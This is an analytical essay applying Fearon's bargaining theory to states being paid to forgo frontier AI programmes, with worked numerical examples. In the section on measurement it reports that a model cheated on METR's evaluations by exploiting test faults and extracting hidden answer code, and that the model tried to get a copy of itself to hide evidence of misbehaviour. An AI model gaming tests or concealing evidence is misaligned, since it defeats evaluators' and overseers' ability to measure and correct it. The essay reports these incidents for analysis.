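There are no real offers to study, so the predictions below are deductions from theory. They apply Fearon's take-it-or-leave-it game to a purchase of restraint, using invented figures.

As in the earlier example, the payer gains 120 from a state's restraint and can make only one offer. This time the payer thinks the state is equally likely to value its own programme at any figure from 0 to 100.

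An offer of t has a probability of t/100 of being high enough. If the state accepts, the payer keeps 120 − t, so its average gain is

t(120 − t)/100.

Raising an offer of t by one unit wins over one more state in a hundred, which brings the payer 120 − t. It also adds one unit to the price for each of the t states in a hundred that would have accepted anyway. The gain equals the added expense when 120 − t = t, so the best offer is 60.

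Forty per cent of states refuse this offer of 60. Each refusal prevents a deal that would have helped both sides, because restraint is worth 120 to the payer and no state values its programme at more than 100. The payer could avoid all refusals by offering 100, but its average gain would be 20, compared with 36 from offering 60.

The states that accept have values spread evenly from 0 to 60, so on average they would have accepted 30. The other 30 they are paid is their information rent. Over all possible states, deals could have produced an average joint gain of 70. The payer gets 36 of this, the state gets 18, and the remaining 16 is lost because some states refuse.

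The payer's best offer is half of what it gains from restraint, up to 100, so a payer that gains more loses fewer deals.

| Payer's gain from restraint | Best offer | Chance of refusal | Chance of losing a deal that would have helped both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 60% | 40% |
| 120 | 60 | 40% | 40% |
| 160 | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| 200 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

At a gain of 80, one state in five values its programme too highly for any deal, so its refusal wastes nothing.

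Deals fail because the payer is uncertain how much the state values its programme, not because the state values it highly. If the payer knew that the value lay between 80 and 100, its best offer would be 100. That is a high price, but no deal would fail. Even if the payer could learn only whether the value was above or below 50, it would offer 85 if above and 50 if below, and refusals would fall from 40 per cent to 15 per cent.

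The 40 per cent figure also depends on the payer's attitude to risk. Offering 80 instead of 60 would halve the refusals and reduce the payer's average gain only from 36 to 32. A government that feared a catastrophe might accept that reduction, so the theory's prediction that some offers will fail is firmer than its prediction of how many.

### Declarations of ambition

Suppose the payer promised 90 to any state that declared a serious frontier programme and 45 to any state that did not. A state at 20 would earn an extra 45 by declaring one. A state at 70 would also declare one, since it would accept 90 but not 45. Only states above 90 would have nothing to gain, because they would refuse both offers. The payer would learn almost nothing from the declaration, and its best offer would still be 60.

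This is Fearon's cheap-talk result with the roles changed. It predicts that a payer should ignore a country's national AI strategies, speeches about technological independence and promises of future spending, unless the country would lose something by issuing them. The United Arab Emirates, for example, announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in May 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due to open in 2026. Once running, those 200 megawatts would be much better evidence of what the country could do than the other 4,800 that are still only planned.

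A state that has built less than it planned was not necessarily bluffing. Developers open large sites in stages, and governments make announcements to attract investors, suppliers and voters. Most of these plans would look the same if nobody had thought of paying for restraint.

A public promise might affect the price if a leader would lose support by breaking it. Suppose leaders promise their voters a national frontier model, and a leader who later sells the programme loses support worth 20. The lowest price each state will accept rises by 20. If the payer's view of what the programmes are worth does not change, its best offer rises only from 60 to 70. States that sell end up 10 worse off than they would have been without the promise, and half of all states sell instead of 60 per cent. Leaders may still make such promises to win elections, but in this example they would not make them to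 get more money from a payer.

A boast can also be informative if it provokes someone, as Trager argued about private threats. If China claimed to be overtaking American laboratories, it could face tighter chip controls. A state that badly needed foreign chips would have reason to keep quiet, so a state that boasts anyway reveals something about how well it could manage without them.

### Building to be believed

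If a state's claims about its programme don't change the offer, the state may try to prove the programme's value by building something. Suppose the payer thinks the programme is worth either 40 or 90 to the state, and the two sides always settle halfway between that value and the payer's 120. The state gets 80 if the payer believes the value is 40, and 105 if the payer believes it is 90.

A state at 90 can train a respectable model for 10, while a state at 40 would have to spend 30 because its engineers are less experienced. If the payer treats the model as proof of a high value, the state at 90 builds one and is left with 95, which beats the 90 it would get without a deal. The state at 40 would be left with only 75 by building one, so it takes 80 without building anything. The payer can now tell the two states apart, but the state at 90 has spent 10 on a model that the deal then requires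 it to abandon.

If the weaker state could build the model for 20, it would copy the signal and end up with 85. The stronger state would then have to build a larger model that the weaker state could not match for less than 25. Cheaper training methods therefore do not necessarily make signalling cheaper, because they may only increase the size of the system a state must build to be believed.

The prediction changes if the payer can dictate the price. A state that proves its programme is worth 90 will then be offered exactly 90, so it gains nothing from the proof. A state whose programme is worth 40 gains 50 if it passes the programme off as worth 90. Honest states should therefore build just to demonstrate their programmes' worth only when they expect a share of the joint gain, whereas a bluffing state profits even without a share.

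Some demonstrations cost much less than others. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train a frontier model but only a small cluster to run it. A government that shows visitors a working system has therefore shown little about its ability to train one. Much of the system's performance may also come from copying another developer's model. According to the Los Angeles Times, the White House accused Chinese actors in an April 2026 memo of large campaigns to *distil* American frontier models, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities at a fraction of the cost. A payer that judged a state by a distilled model would overestimate what the state could build with nothing to copy.

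The prospect of payment can speed up the development that the payer wants to stop, much as credits for destroying HFC-23 encouraged factories to produce it. If the talks then failed, the state would be closer to a frontier system than before.

An observer would find it hard to identify this motive because there are other reasons to accumulate chips. Barnett describes how states that expect a global ban on advanced AI might stockpile computing power beforehand to keep some unmonitored capability after the ban begins. Hiding chips would suggest a plan to evade a ban, since a state trying to impress a payer wants outsiders to see them. But a government could show some chips and hide others, and companies also buy chips to sell AI services.

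### Why a state might turn down a good first offer

So far the payer has made only one offer. Suppose instead that it buys restraint one year at a time, for two years, and that the programme is worth the same to the state in each year.

If the payer offers 60 in the first year and assumes the state answers honestly, it will offer 60 again if the state accepts. If the state refuses, the payer will infer a value above 60 and offer 90, the best second offer in that case. A state that values its programme at 50 a year would collect 120 over the two years by accepting both offers. By refusing the first, it would get 50 from its own programme and then 90 from the payer, a total of 140. It therefore refuses, even though the first offer is higher than its value.

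A payer that foresees this must raise its first offer to compensate states for what they reveal by accepting. With these figures, its best first-year offer is 84. States whose own programme is worth 48 or less a year accept, and the payer then offers them only 48 in the second year, because it has learned that they need no more. The other states refuse, and the payer offers them 84 in the second year. A state whose programme is worth exactly 48 does equally well either way, since it gets 84 and then 48 if it accepts, or 48 from its programme and then 84 if it refuses.

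In this example, 52 per cent of states turn down the first offer, compared with 40 per cent when there was only one offer. The payer gains an average of 64.8 over the two years. It would gain 72 if it could commit in advance to offering 60 in both years, whatever it learned. Its difficulty is partly a commitment problem, because states cannot trust it to ignore what it learns from an acceptance.

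The theory therefore predicts that states will be slow to accept a first offer, and that the price of restraint may fall sharply after they do. The same pattern might appear across similar states. If one Gulf state accepted a low price, the payer would probably lower its estimate of what a neighbour needed, so the neighbour would have reason to hope that no state in the region accepted an offer first.

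The calculation assumes that a year of restraint leaves the state's prospects unchanged. If the state falls behind during that year, as Stafford and Trager's laggard does, its programme loses value and the next offer can fall for that reason too. A state that foresaw this would want a still larger payment at the start.

### States that could never have built the technology

Suppose each real contender would accept 60 for restraint that is worth 120 to the payer. An offer of 60 also attracts pretenders that could never have built the system.

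If half of the states that come forward are pretenders, the payer spends 120 for every contender it stops, which is exactly what that contender's restraint is worth. Once more than half are pretenders, paying everyone loses money. In general, the largest share of pretenders that the payer can tolerate is

1 − (price ÷ gain from a real contender's restraint).

At a price of 90, the limit falls to 25 per cent. If the gain from restraint were 200 and the price still 60, the limit would rise to 70 per cent.

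Pretenders also make deals with real contenders more likely to fail. In the earlier case, contenders had values spread from 0 to 100. If one applicant in five is a pretender who will accept any offer, part of every increase in the offer goes to applicants who give nothing in return. The payer's best offer drops from 60 to 47.5, and the share of real contenders that refuse rises from 40 to 52.5 per cent. If one applicant in three is a pretender, the best offer is 35 and 65 per cent of real contenders refuse. False applications therefore hurt capable states as well as the payer.

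The number of pretenders depends on the offer. If ten states could build frontier AI, a payer offering 60 to any state that asked would lose money once eleven pretenders also accepted. Dennis and colleagues named mainly two frontier states in January 2025, while almost any government could publish an AI strategy. An offer open to all states would therefore be more vulnerable to pretenders than an offer to one country with a record of training large models.

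The payer has some information about who could build frontier AI. Barnett points out that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance. A country with no such site and no means of getting one is an unlikely contender. Countries with plenty of money and some chips but little experience of training frontier models are harder to judge. They might hire the engineers and succeed, and their governments may not know whether they would.

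### When the two sides disagree about who can catch up

According to VOA's account of the September agreement, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the theory, the important question is whether the United States also believes that China can catch up.

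In the earlier example, a working system was worth 160 to the state and an attempt cost 20. If success would harm the payer by 240 and a failed programme would do it no harm, an even chance of success makes restraint worth 120 to the payer.

| Chance of success | Lowest price the state accepts | Most the payer will give |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | 60 |
| 50% | 60 | 120 |
| 75% | 100 | 180 |

Every row has a bargaining range if both sides share that row's estimate. But if the state puts its chance at 75 per cent and the payer puts it at 25, the state needs 100 and the payer will give at most 60, so they cannot reach a deal.

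This is mutual optimism applied to a purchase. It suggests that a deal is possible whether China is far behind or nearly level, but only if the two governments have roughly similar views of China's prospects. Their public statements in 2026 do not suggest that they did. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. He may have believed it, but a potential buyer has an incentive to talk down what it might buy, so his statement is no better as evidence than a seller's boast.

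Under the common prior, each government should take the other's stubbornness as a sign that the other has private information. The American government would raise its estimate if China turned down a generous price, and China would wonder why the Americans were so calm. Fearon found no clear case of a government revising its estimate of an opponent's military strength in this way, which is a reason to doubt that governments would do it with AI.

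### Why an offer may look like a trap

Sullivan's remark suggests that the state may think the payer knows more about the technology than the state does, or that the payer will not keep its side of the bargain. The basic model leaves out this problem.

Suppose a state thinks frontier AI is equally likely to be a disappointment, which would make the state's programme worth 30, or a success, which would make it worth 90. It therefore values the programme at 60. The payer, which is ahead and already knows the answer, offers 70, which is more than the state's estimate. But a payer that knew the technology was disappointing would have little to fear and no reason to make an offer, so the state should conclude that its programme is worth 90 and refuse.

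A deal is still possible, because the payer could offer 95 and keep a gain of 25. But the offer has led the state to value the programme more, so the price goes up. The effect should be strongest when the payer leads the field, as the United States does, and weakest when the payer has no advanced programme of its own.

Distrust of the payer's promises can do as much damage. If a state sees only a 70 per cent chance that the payer will deliver, it values an offer of 60 at 42. In the model with values from 0 to 100, 58 per cent of states would then refuse. An honest payer could raise its offer, but 60 would still be the most profitable, because distrust reduces the chance of acceptance by the same proportion at any price it might consider.

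*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make a related promise believable. In the paper, restraint means that the United States would acquire very powerful AI but commit itself not to use it to threaten other countries' survival, rather than forgo development. The plan, which involves no payments, aims to discourage those countries from starting a war to stop the United States from acquiring such AI.

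Their analysis is nevertheless relevant to a payer's credibility. They describe a *power shift problem*, in which a government's behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do once AI had freed it from outside constraints. They also describe a *type shift problem*, in which a signal from one administration may give another country little information about the next. Models of costly signals usually assume that a state's intentions stay the same, but leaders and their aims change. A forgoing state that had accepted American security guarantees would face both problems, since it would have given up its own programme while the payer's AI went on improving.

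Patell and Guest are more optimistic when the other country is uncertain about American capabilities and intentions. A country that doubts whether the United States could or would dominate it has less reason to attack, so it needs less reassurance to decide against war. Uncertainty has the opposite effect in the purchase model, where a buyer who is unsure of the price is tempted to make a low offer.

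### Rewards for not attacking

In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller examines how to prevent attacks on the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level at which AI could match people across a wide range of tasks. The editors' summary lists "reassuring and rewarding" as one of his three approaches. A state developing AGI could offer transparency or share technology so that other states would prefer the existing situation to an attack.

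Here the state developing AI pays, and the other state gives up an attack instead of a programme. Hidden information still creates an incentive to misrepresent, but now a state that would never have attacked has a reason to look dangerous, because the payment goes to states that seem likely to attack. The developer also has to distinguish real threats from pretenders, and it may find it easier to count the other state's aircraft than to judge whether that state would use them.

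Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. A payer can therefore only estimate its gain from restraint. In a chapter of the same collection, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free nuclear-armed states from their vulnerability to each other's weapons. A payer that accepted this would value another nuclear power's restraint less. If its gain fell from 120 to 80, its best offer would fall to 40 and the chance of refusal would rise to 60 per cent. Fearon is more worried that AGI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, which would give a payer reason to care about restraint by many more states.

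### Raising the cost instead of paying

A payer can also reduce the value of the state's programme. Suppose export controls make every programme worth 20 less, so that values run from minus 20 to 80. Now 20 per cent of states stop without being paid. The payer's best offer falls to 50, which persuades another half of all states to stop. The remaining 30 per cent continue, compared with 40 per cent without controls. Controls and payments can therefore work together, although states that would have stopped anyway also collect the money. The example ignores what controls cost the payer.

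A state under export controls has an incentive to show that they do not harm it. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips that American licences let them buy, as China tried to develop its own. Giving up useful chips is more informative than a speech about self-reliance, because a state that depended on them would lose more by doing so. But it mainly shows that Chinese leaders are willing to accept losses for independence, not that Chinese chips are good enough. The government may simply want to protect a domestic industry.

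### Suspicions about China

Americans mostly suspect China of understating its AI capabilities, whereas a market for restraint would encourage it to overstate them. The Los Angeles Times warns of a pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind the United States and obtains greater concessions. It compares this with China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cybersecurity talks, both of which produced agreements that Washington now thinks put American companies at a disadvantage.

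In the purchase model, a state that plays down its capability hurts itself. If the payer lowers its estimate of the state's chance of success from 50 to 25 per cent, it will think the state would accept 20 instead of 60. The two kinds of misrepresentation are consistent because states use them to win different concessions. A state that wants help or exemptions because it is behind has a reason to look weak, whereas one that wants payment for removing a threat has a reason to look strong. A government that wanted both, or wanted to avoid export controls while it negotiated a payment, would have to tell different stories to different officials.

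Some Americans also suspect China of hiding its aims. Chinese officials say they are more interested in applying AI across the economy than in building AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said people in Washington wonder whether this emphasis on applications is a "fake out" for a secret programme. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI or as unaware of its risks as it claims.

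China's claims to be behind may help it in negotiations, but there is good evidence that they are at least partly true. According to the newspaper, most insiders think Beijing's guidance to its own companies reveals its real intentions, and those companies concentrate on applications. Sheehan points to a gap in money as well as chips. OpenAI was valued at close to $800 billion, and leading publicly listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. Remler himself says the heads of top Chinese laboratories complain openly about their shortage of computing power.

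The training cost reported by the Chinese company DeepSeek is another example of a number that is convenient but not necessarily false. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of processor time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators treated it as the cost of the whole project. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that the company's hardware alone had cost more than $1 billion. Both numbers could be roughly right, because the first is the rental price of a single training run and the second is the cost of equipment used for many runs.

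A low cost figure would help a state that wanted to sell restraint. If a payer thought an attempt cost 5 instead of 20, it would raise its estimate of the programme's value from 60 to 75. It would also make export controls look ineffective. But DeepSeek is a company, it disclosed what its figure left out, and it had commercial reasons to advertise its efficiency. Nothing in the episode suggests that it hoped anyone would pay China to stop.

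None of these cases is evidence that a state has exaggerated an AI programme to be paid for giving it up. They do not count against the prediction either, because a state has little reason to bluff for a payment that nobody has offered. The best early evidence would be a government changing what it says and builds once payment becomes a serious possibility. For example, a country that had described itself as a user of foreign AI might begin to present itself as a future rival to the laboratories that make it.

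## Where fast-moving AI capabilities strain the theory

The predictions about offers, boasts and refusals rest on three assumptions that bargaining theory took from wars and sales: a state knows how strong it is, that knowledge stays accurate while the parties bargain, and the bargain does not determine who will be stronger afterwards. These assumptions fit an army or a refrigerant factory fairly well. They fit frontier AI less well, because it improves within months, private companies build most of it, and its developers cannot always measure what it can do.

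### When nobody knows the hidden fact

Information can be private only if somebody has it, and the offer model assumes that the state knows what its programme is worth. But a state can know this only as well as its developers can measure their systems, and in June 2026 an attempt to measure a leading model produced no reliable result.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the measured time horizon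 depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, which equals about 18 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but it based that judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

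A deal can be easier to reach when neither side knows what the programme is worth. In the earlier example, the payer gains 120 from restraint and the programme is worth anything from 0 to 100 to the state. If the state doesn't know the figure either and cares only about its average result, it values the programme at 50. The payer offers 50, the state accepts, and the payer keeps 70. When the state knew the figure, it refused the payer's best offer four times in ten, and the payer gained only 36 on average. Without that knowledge, the state never refuses and earns no information rent, which reverses the theory's main prediction.

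However, the state has a reason to find out more before it answers. If a test would reveal the programme's exact value, the state could accept the offer of 50 when the programme was worth less and refuse when it was worth more. This choice is worth an average of 12.5 to the state, so it would pay up to that much for the test. Half of the states that ran the test would refuse the offer. Better measurement therefore helps the two sides agree if both see the result, but it can prevent a deal if only the state sees it.

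The two sides must also draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, which METR's figures make difficult. A state that wanted payment could quote 270 hours and a payer could quote 11 without either lying. If each came to believe the figure it preferred, they might find no price that suited both. That failure would be closer to the bounded rationality that Fearon set aside in 1995, and would not come from private information.

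### Whether shared ambiguity is dangerous

In her RAND collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Outsiders can count missiles, but they cannot easily inspect the data, private code and computing clusters that AI progress depends on. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new system is defensive will assume the worst and expand its own programme, which alarms the rival.

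Unlike the state in the offer model, Kreps's states do not give good and bad possibilities equal weight. A government that planned for the worst would value its programme near the top of the range, for fear of giving up the one system that mattered. It would refuse an offer of 50, even though it knew no more than the payer. Shared ignorance helps bargaining only if governments are fairly willing to accept risk, which is doubtful when they believe their survival is at stake.

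Kreps concludes that fast, visible progress towards AGI could be safer than slow, obscure progress. She assumes that rivals could follow each other's progress through published test results, the size of computing facilities and what developers disclose about their models. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is a problem for this argument, because rivals learn little from a published result if its value depends on a disputed scoring rule. Outsiders could still estimate a rival's computing power.

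Her remedy also has a drawback that Miles Brundage describes in the same collection. Companies once held some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 their reports typically described a few days or weeks of outside testing. Brundage attributes part of the change to better safety processes and part to competition. If a faster race shortens testing further, it will weaken the measurements that Kreps wants rivals to rely on.

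In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein gives several reasons why an AI system's strength is hard to estimate. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a conflict. Developers have little insight into how a trained system reaches its goals, and it may behave differently in conditions its training did not cover. There is also no record of earlier conflicts to learn from.

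Goldstein considers the objection that the two sides might find the estimate equally hard and so agree on the odds. He answers that they may analyse evidence differently, that humans tend to be overconfident, and that bluffing may have a larger effect when so little is known. His subject is a conflict between AI systems and humanity, so not all of this applies to two governments. Governments read the same research and can hire the same kinds of experts, so they are less likely to analyse evidence differently. But they have the same difficulty measuring AI as the two sides in his case, and the same temptation to bluff.

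His claim about bluffing applies better to demonstrations than to words. Suppose a payer thinks a programme is worth about 50, then sees a demonstration that suggests 90. If the payer gives its earlier estimate and the demonstration equal weight, its new estimate is 70. If it gives the earlier estimate three times as much weight, its new estimate is only 60. A payer with little earlier information is therefore easier to impress, and a state gains more by choosing what to show. Plain statements still have no effect in Fearon's cheap-talk model, however uncertain the payer is.

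### A secret that goes out of date

Japan's ten years of army reform gave it an advantage that Russia could not have matched in a few months. A secret lead in AI may last much less time. Suppose a state has a hidden model four months ahead of its best public one, and the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. The hidden model can then handle tasks twice as long as the public one can, but four months later the state's rivals may have public models that are just as good.

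A payer buying two years of restraint needs to know what the state would otherwise have built by then, and the capability the state is hiding now is only a small part of that. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI models' time horizon doubles every 89 days, based on models released since 2024, or every 196 days, based on the full series since 2019. Over two years, the faster rate produces about eight doublings and the slower one fewer than four. The table starts from a state whose public model has a time horizon of 10 hours and whose hidden model has a time horizon of 20 hours.

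| Forecast for two years ahead | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from the public model | 130 hours | 2,900 hours |
| Starting from the hidden model | 260 hours | 5,900 hours |

Discovering the hidden model would double the payer's forecast, but knowing the right growth rate could change it by a factor of 22. An inspector who found the model would therefore remove only a small part of the payer's uncertainty, and the state, which already knows about the model, would be nearly as uncertain as the payer. This weakens the theory's prediction, because the state has less of an advantage to exploit than it would if the forecast depended mainly on a secret about its present strength.

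With these two growth rates, the secret is a larger unknown than the pace of progress only for deals shorter than about five and a half months. A payer could buy restraint a few months at a time to avoid forecasting so far ahead, but some states would then turn down early offers in the hope of better ones.

A laboratory that had secretly found a better way to train models might know that it would progress faster than everyone else expected. Its advantage would grow with every doubling instead of disappearing within months. A payer therefore has more to fear from a hidden method than from a hidden model. The method would also be harder to find, since a few researchers could simply remember the essential idea.

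Experts who rely on public evidence also disagree about the pace. In the September 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe thought AGI could arrive in the early to mid-2030s, and Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away. Differing definitions account for some of the spread, but two governments that consulted different experts could disagree widely even if neither had private information.

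One series of tests is not enough to forecast what a particular state will build, so the doubling example shows only how large the two kinds of uncertainty could be relative to each other.

- The tasks are mostly about software, and a model that handles tasks twice as long is not necessarily worth twice as much to a government. One doubling may change nothing, while another makes a dangerous use possible.
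- METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models and sometimes omits a release or adds it late. A secret programme would not appear there at all.
- METR did not retest the oldest models when it introduced new tasks in January 2026. The 196-day figure comes from a trend that combines results from the old tests and the new ones.
- In a progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models complete so many of them that the set can hardly tell stronger models apart. METR had also corrected an error in its modelling.

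The two growth rates also describe different periods. The recent rate may reflect a lasting change or a temporary burst, and a state with too few chips might not keep up with either rate.

### Companies that know more than their governments

Bargaining theory treats a state as a single party that knows its own secrets. In frontier AI, the company that builds a model usually knows more than its government about what the model can do, and the company chooses what to tell ministers, investors and outside testers. Kreps points out that companies' timetables and incentives can differ from governments', which makes it harder for a government to send clear signals.

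Companies have their own reasons to exaggerate what AI can do. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the RAND collection, advises a leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential if its rival feels insecure. He adds that the American government has little influence over such claims compared with companies and individuals who want to attract investment. A foreign government may mistake a company's sales pitch for a statement of national strength. The company's own government may also believe the pitch and sincerely ask a high price for restraint.

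Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting a valuable method from competitors, and they may want to avoid alarming regulators. OpenAI did tell METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. These disclosures don't look like boasting. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. A payer that relied on tests of this kind would have to trust the company as well as the state.

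When a company owns the programme, buying restraint may require two bargains, one between the foreign payer and the government and one between the government and the company. Suppose only the company knows what the programme is worth to it, and this value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The government gets no value from the programme itself. It has to compensate the company for stopping and keeps the rest of the foreign payment.

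If the payer offers 60, the government's best offer to the company is 30, for the same reason that the payer's best offer in the earlier model was half of 120. Seventy per cent of companies would refuse, compared with the 40 per cent of states that refused when the payer dealt with the owner directly. The payer's average gain falls from 36 to 18, and no other offer by the payer would raise it. Refusals increase because the government, like the payer, risks a refusal to get a better price.

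A government that could order the company to stop would not need its consent. If that government counted the company's loss as its own, and knew only that the programme was worth 50 on average, it would accept a payment of 50. Mueller describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled than America's. If he is right, a payer might find it easier to reach a deal with China than with a country whose government had to persuade or compensate private owners. The company would still have a reason to exaggerate its loss, in the hope of changing the government's mind.

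Vaynman and Volpe give some reasons to think that companies can be persuaded. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Other companies have joined international schemes because buyers paid more for certified goods, or because governments provided enforcement that the companies could not. Access to foreign markets might therefore persuade some AI companies more cheaply than cash. But the chemical companies had to accept rules for a business they could continue, whereas paid restraint would require an AI company to give up its most advanced work.

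### What leaks and what spreads

A company's private information may not stay private. Brundage wrote in 2025 that leading AI companies were far from ready to stop capable governments from stealing their models. Theft can reduce a payer's uncertainty, because a payer that obtains a state's best model can test it. It can also make the state's restraint less valuable, because a copy may reach someone who hasn't agreed to any restraint.

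Much of the spread of AI capabilities does not require theft. Some developers publish *open-weight* models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months since January. It measures the lag with an index that combines results from many tests, and the average gap on that index was 8 points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points.

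Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap.

The average also hides differences between tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, because tests miss some of the closed models' qualities. Companies may also have better models they have not released. Four months therefore probably understates the gap between the best open model and the best model in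 existence.

Even so, a free model that is nearly as good reduces the harm a payer can prevent by buying restraint. In the earlier example, a working system would be worth 160 to the state and do 240 worth of harm to the payer. The state had an even chance of success, and the attempt cost it 20. Suppose an open-weight model would provide half the benefit and do half the harm whether or not the state had its own programme. The programme would then add only 20 to what the state would have anyway (half of 80, less 20), and stopping it would save the payer only 60 (half of the remaining 120). A deal would be possible at any price from 20 to 60, instead of from 60 to 120.

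The state still has an incentive to exaggerate its chance of success, but a weaker one, because all states can download the same model and differences in their own ability matter less. Convincing the payer that this chance is 75 per cent instead of 50 would now raise the lowest price the state could believably accept by 20, compared with 40 before.

This calculation assumes that someone else publishes the open-weight model. Several of the best open-weight models in Epoch's data came from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. If a deal with China stopped those companies from developing and publishing new models, it would also slow other countries that depend on them. That would give the payer a reason to value Chinese restraint more highly, and China would have a stronger bargaining position than its own use of AI would justify. A state that only downloads the models would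 have much less restraint to sell.

### When restraint changes the balance of power

In Fearon's basic model, the prize does not affect the odds of winning. A state that sells an ordinary asset can usually expect to be about as strong a year later, but one that sells its AI programme may become weaker while the payer's own programme continues.

Suppose the programme is worth 60 to the state apart from its effect on power. The two sides also have other disputes, in which the state can secure 40 at its present strength. If only the payer has frontier AI, the state will secure just 10. It therefore needs a payment of at least 90, to cover the programme and the 30 it will lose in the other disputes. The payer would pay up to 150, which is its usual gain of 120 plus the 30 it takes from the state.

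Suppose a payment of 100 to a state would suit both parties, but the payer can hand over only 70 before the balance of power shifts against the state. The payer can only promise the other 30, and the state will be too weak to enforce that promise. The state therefore has to refuse, even if it would keep its own side of the deal. Both parties know every number, so neither inspections nor better tests would help. As in Powell's condition for preventive war, the shift in power is too large for the parties to offset with transfers they can rely on.

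The size of the shift depends on how much a lead in AI is worth in a conflict. If the state's share of the other disputes would fall only from 40 to 35, it would need 65, and the advance payment of 70 would be enough. Two governments that disagree about how much a lead is worth will also disagree about whether they can trust each other. An information problem about what AI can do becomes a commitment problem once one side believes the lead would be decisive.

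Goldstein explains that a dispute over whether one party may improve its capabilities is hard to settle by compromise, because any partial permission also shifts some power. He adds that sudden jumps are more dangerous than steady growth, and cites Fearon's earlier argument that rational parties may be able to adjust their bargains as long as power changes continuously. A steady doubling of time horizons would leave room for such adjustments, but an unexpected leap in ability might not.

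Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues suggests that, between nuclear powers, the shift would be much smaller than many people fear. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores almost simultaneously. Because thousands of steps would have to succeed together and nobody could rehearse the whole attack, its planners could not know how likely it was to work, however capable their software.

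A defence would face similar problems. The threatened state could add decoys, make its missiles change course unpredictably, or smuggle weapons into the other country in advance. Fearon notes that Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently because it was worried about American missile defences. He also doubts that AGI could turn ideas into military power quickly, since new weapons need factories and armed forces have to reorganise to use them.

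Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy compared with America's, but its weapons make it very hard to invade. If Fearon is right, resolve would still matter at least as much as capability in disputes between nuclear powers, even as AI advances, and his 1995 argument about hidden resolve would apply to those disputes with little change.

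The argument is much less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from them, or take land of minor importance from a nuclear power. A Gulf state that gave up its AI programme could not threaten nuclear retaliation if the payer later broke its promises. It might ask a nuclear-armed ally for protection, but if that ally was also the payer, the state would depend on one government for both its payment and its safety.

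Deterrence may also fail to reassure leaders who do not share Fearon's view. If they think a rival's AI could soon disarm them, they will treat a promise of payment as worthless, even if they are wrong. Fearon expects states to respond to such fears by building new weapons and changing how they deploy their forces, which would be costly and possibly dangerous. If he is right, deterrence makes a commitment problem between nuclear powers less likely but does not rule it out.

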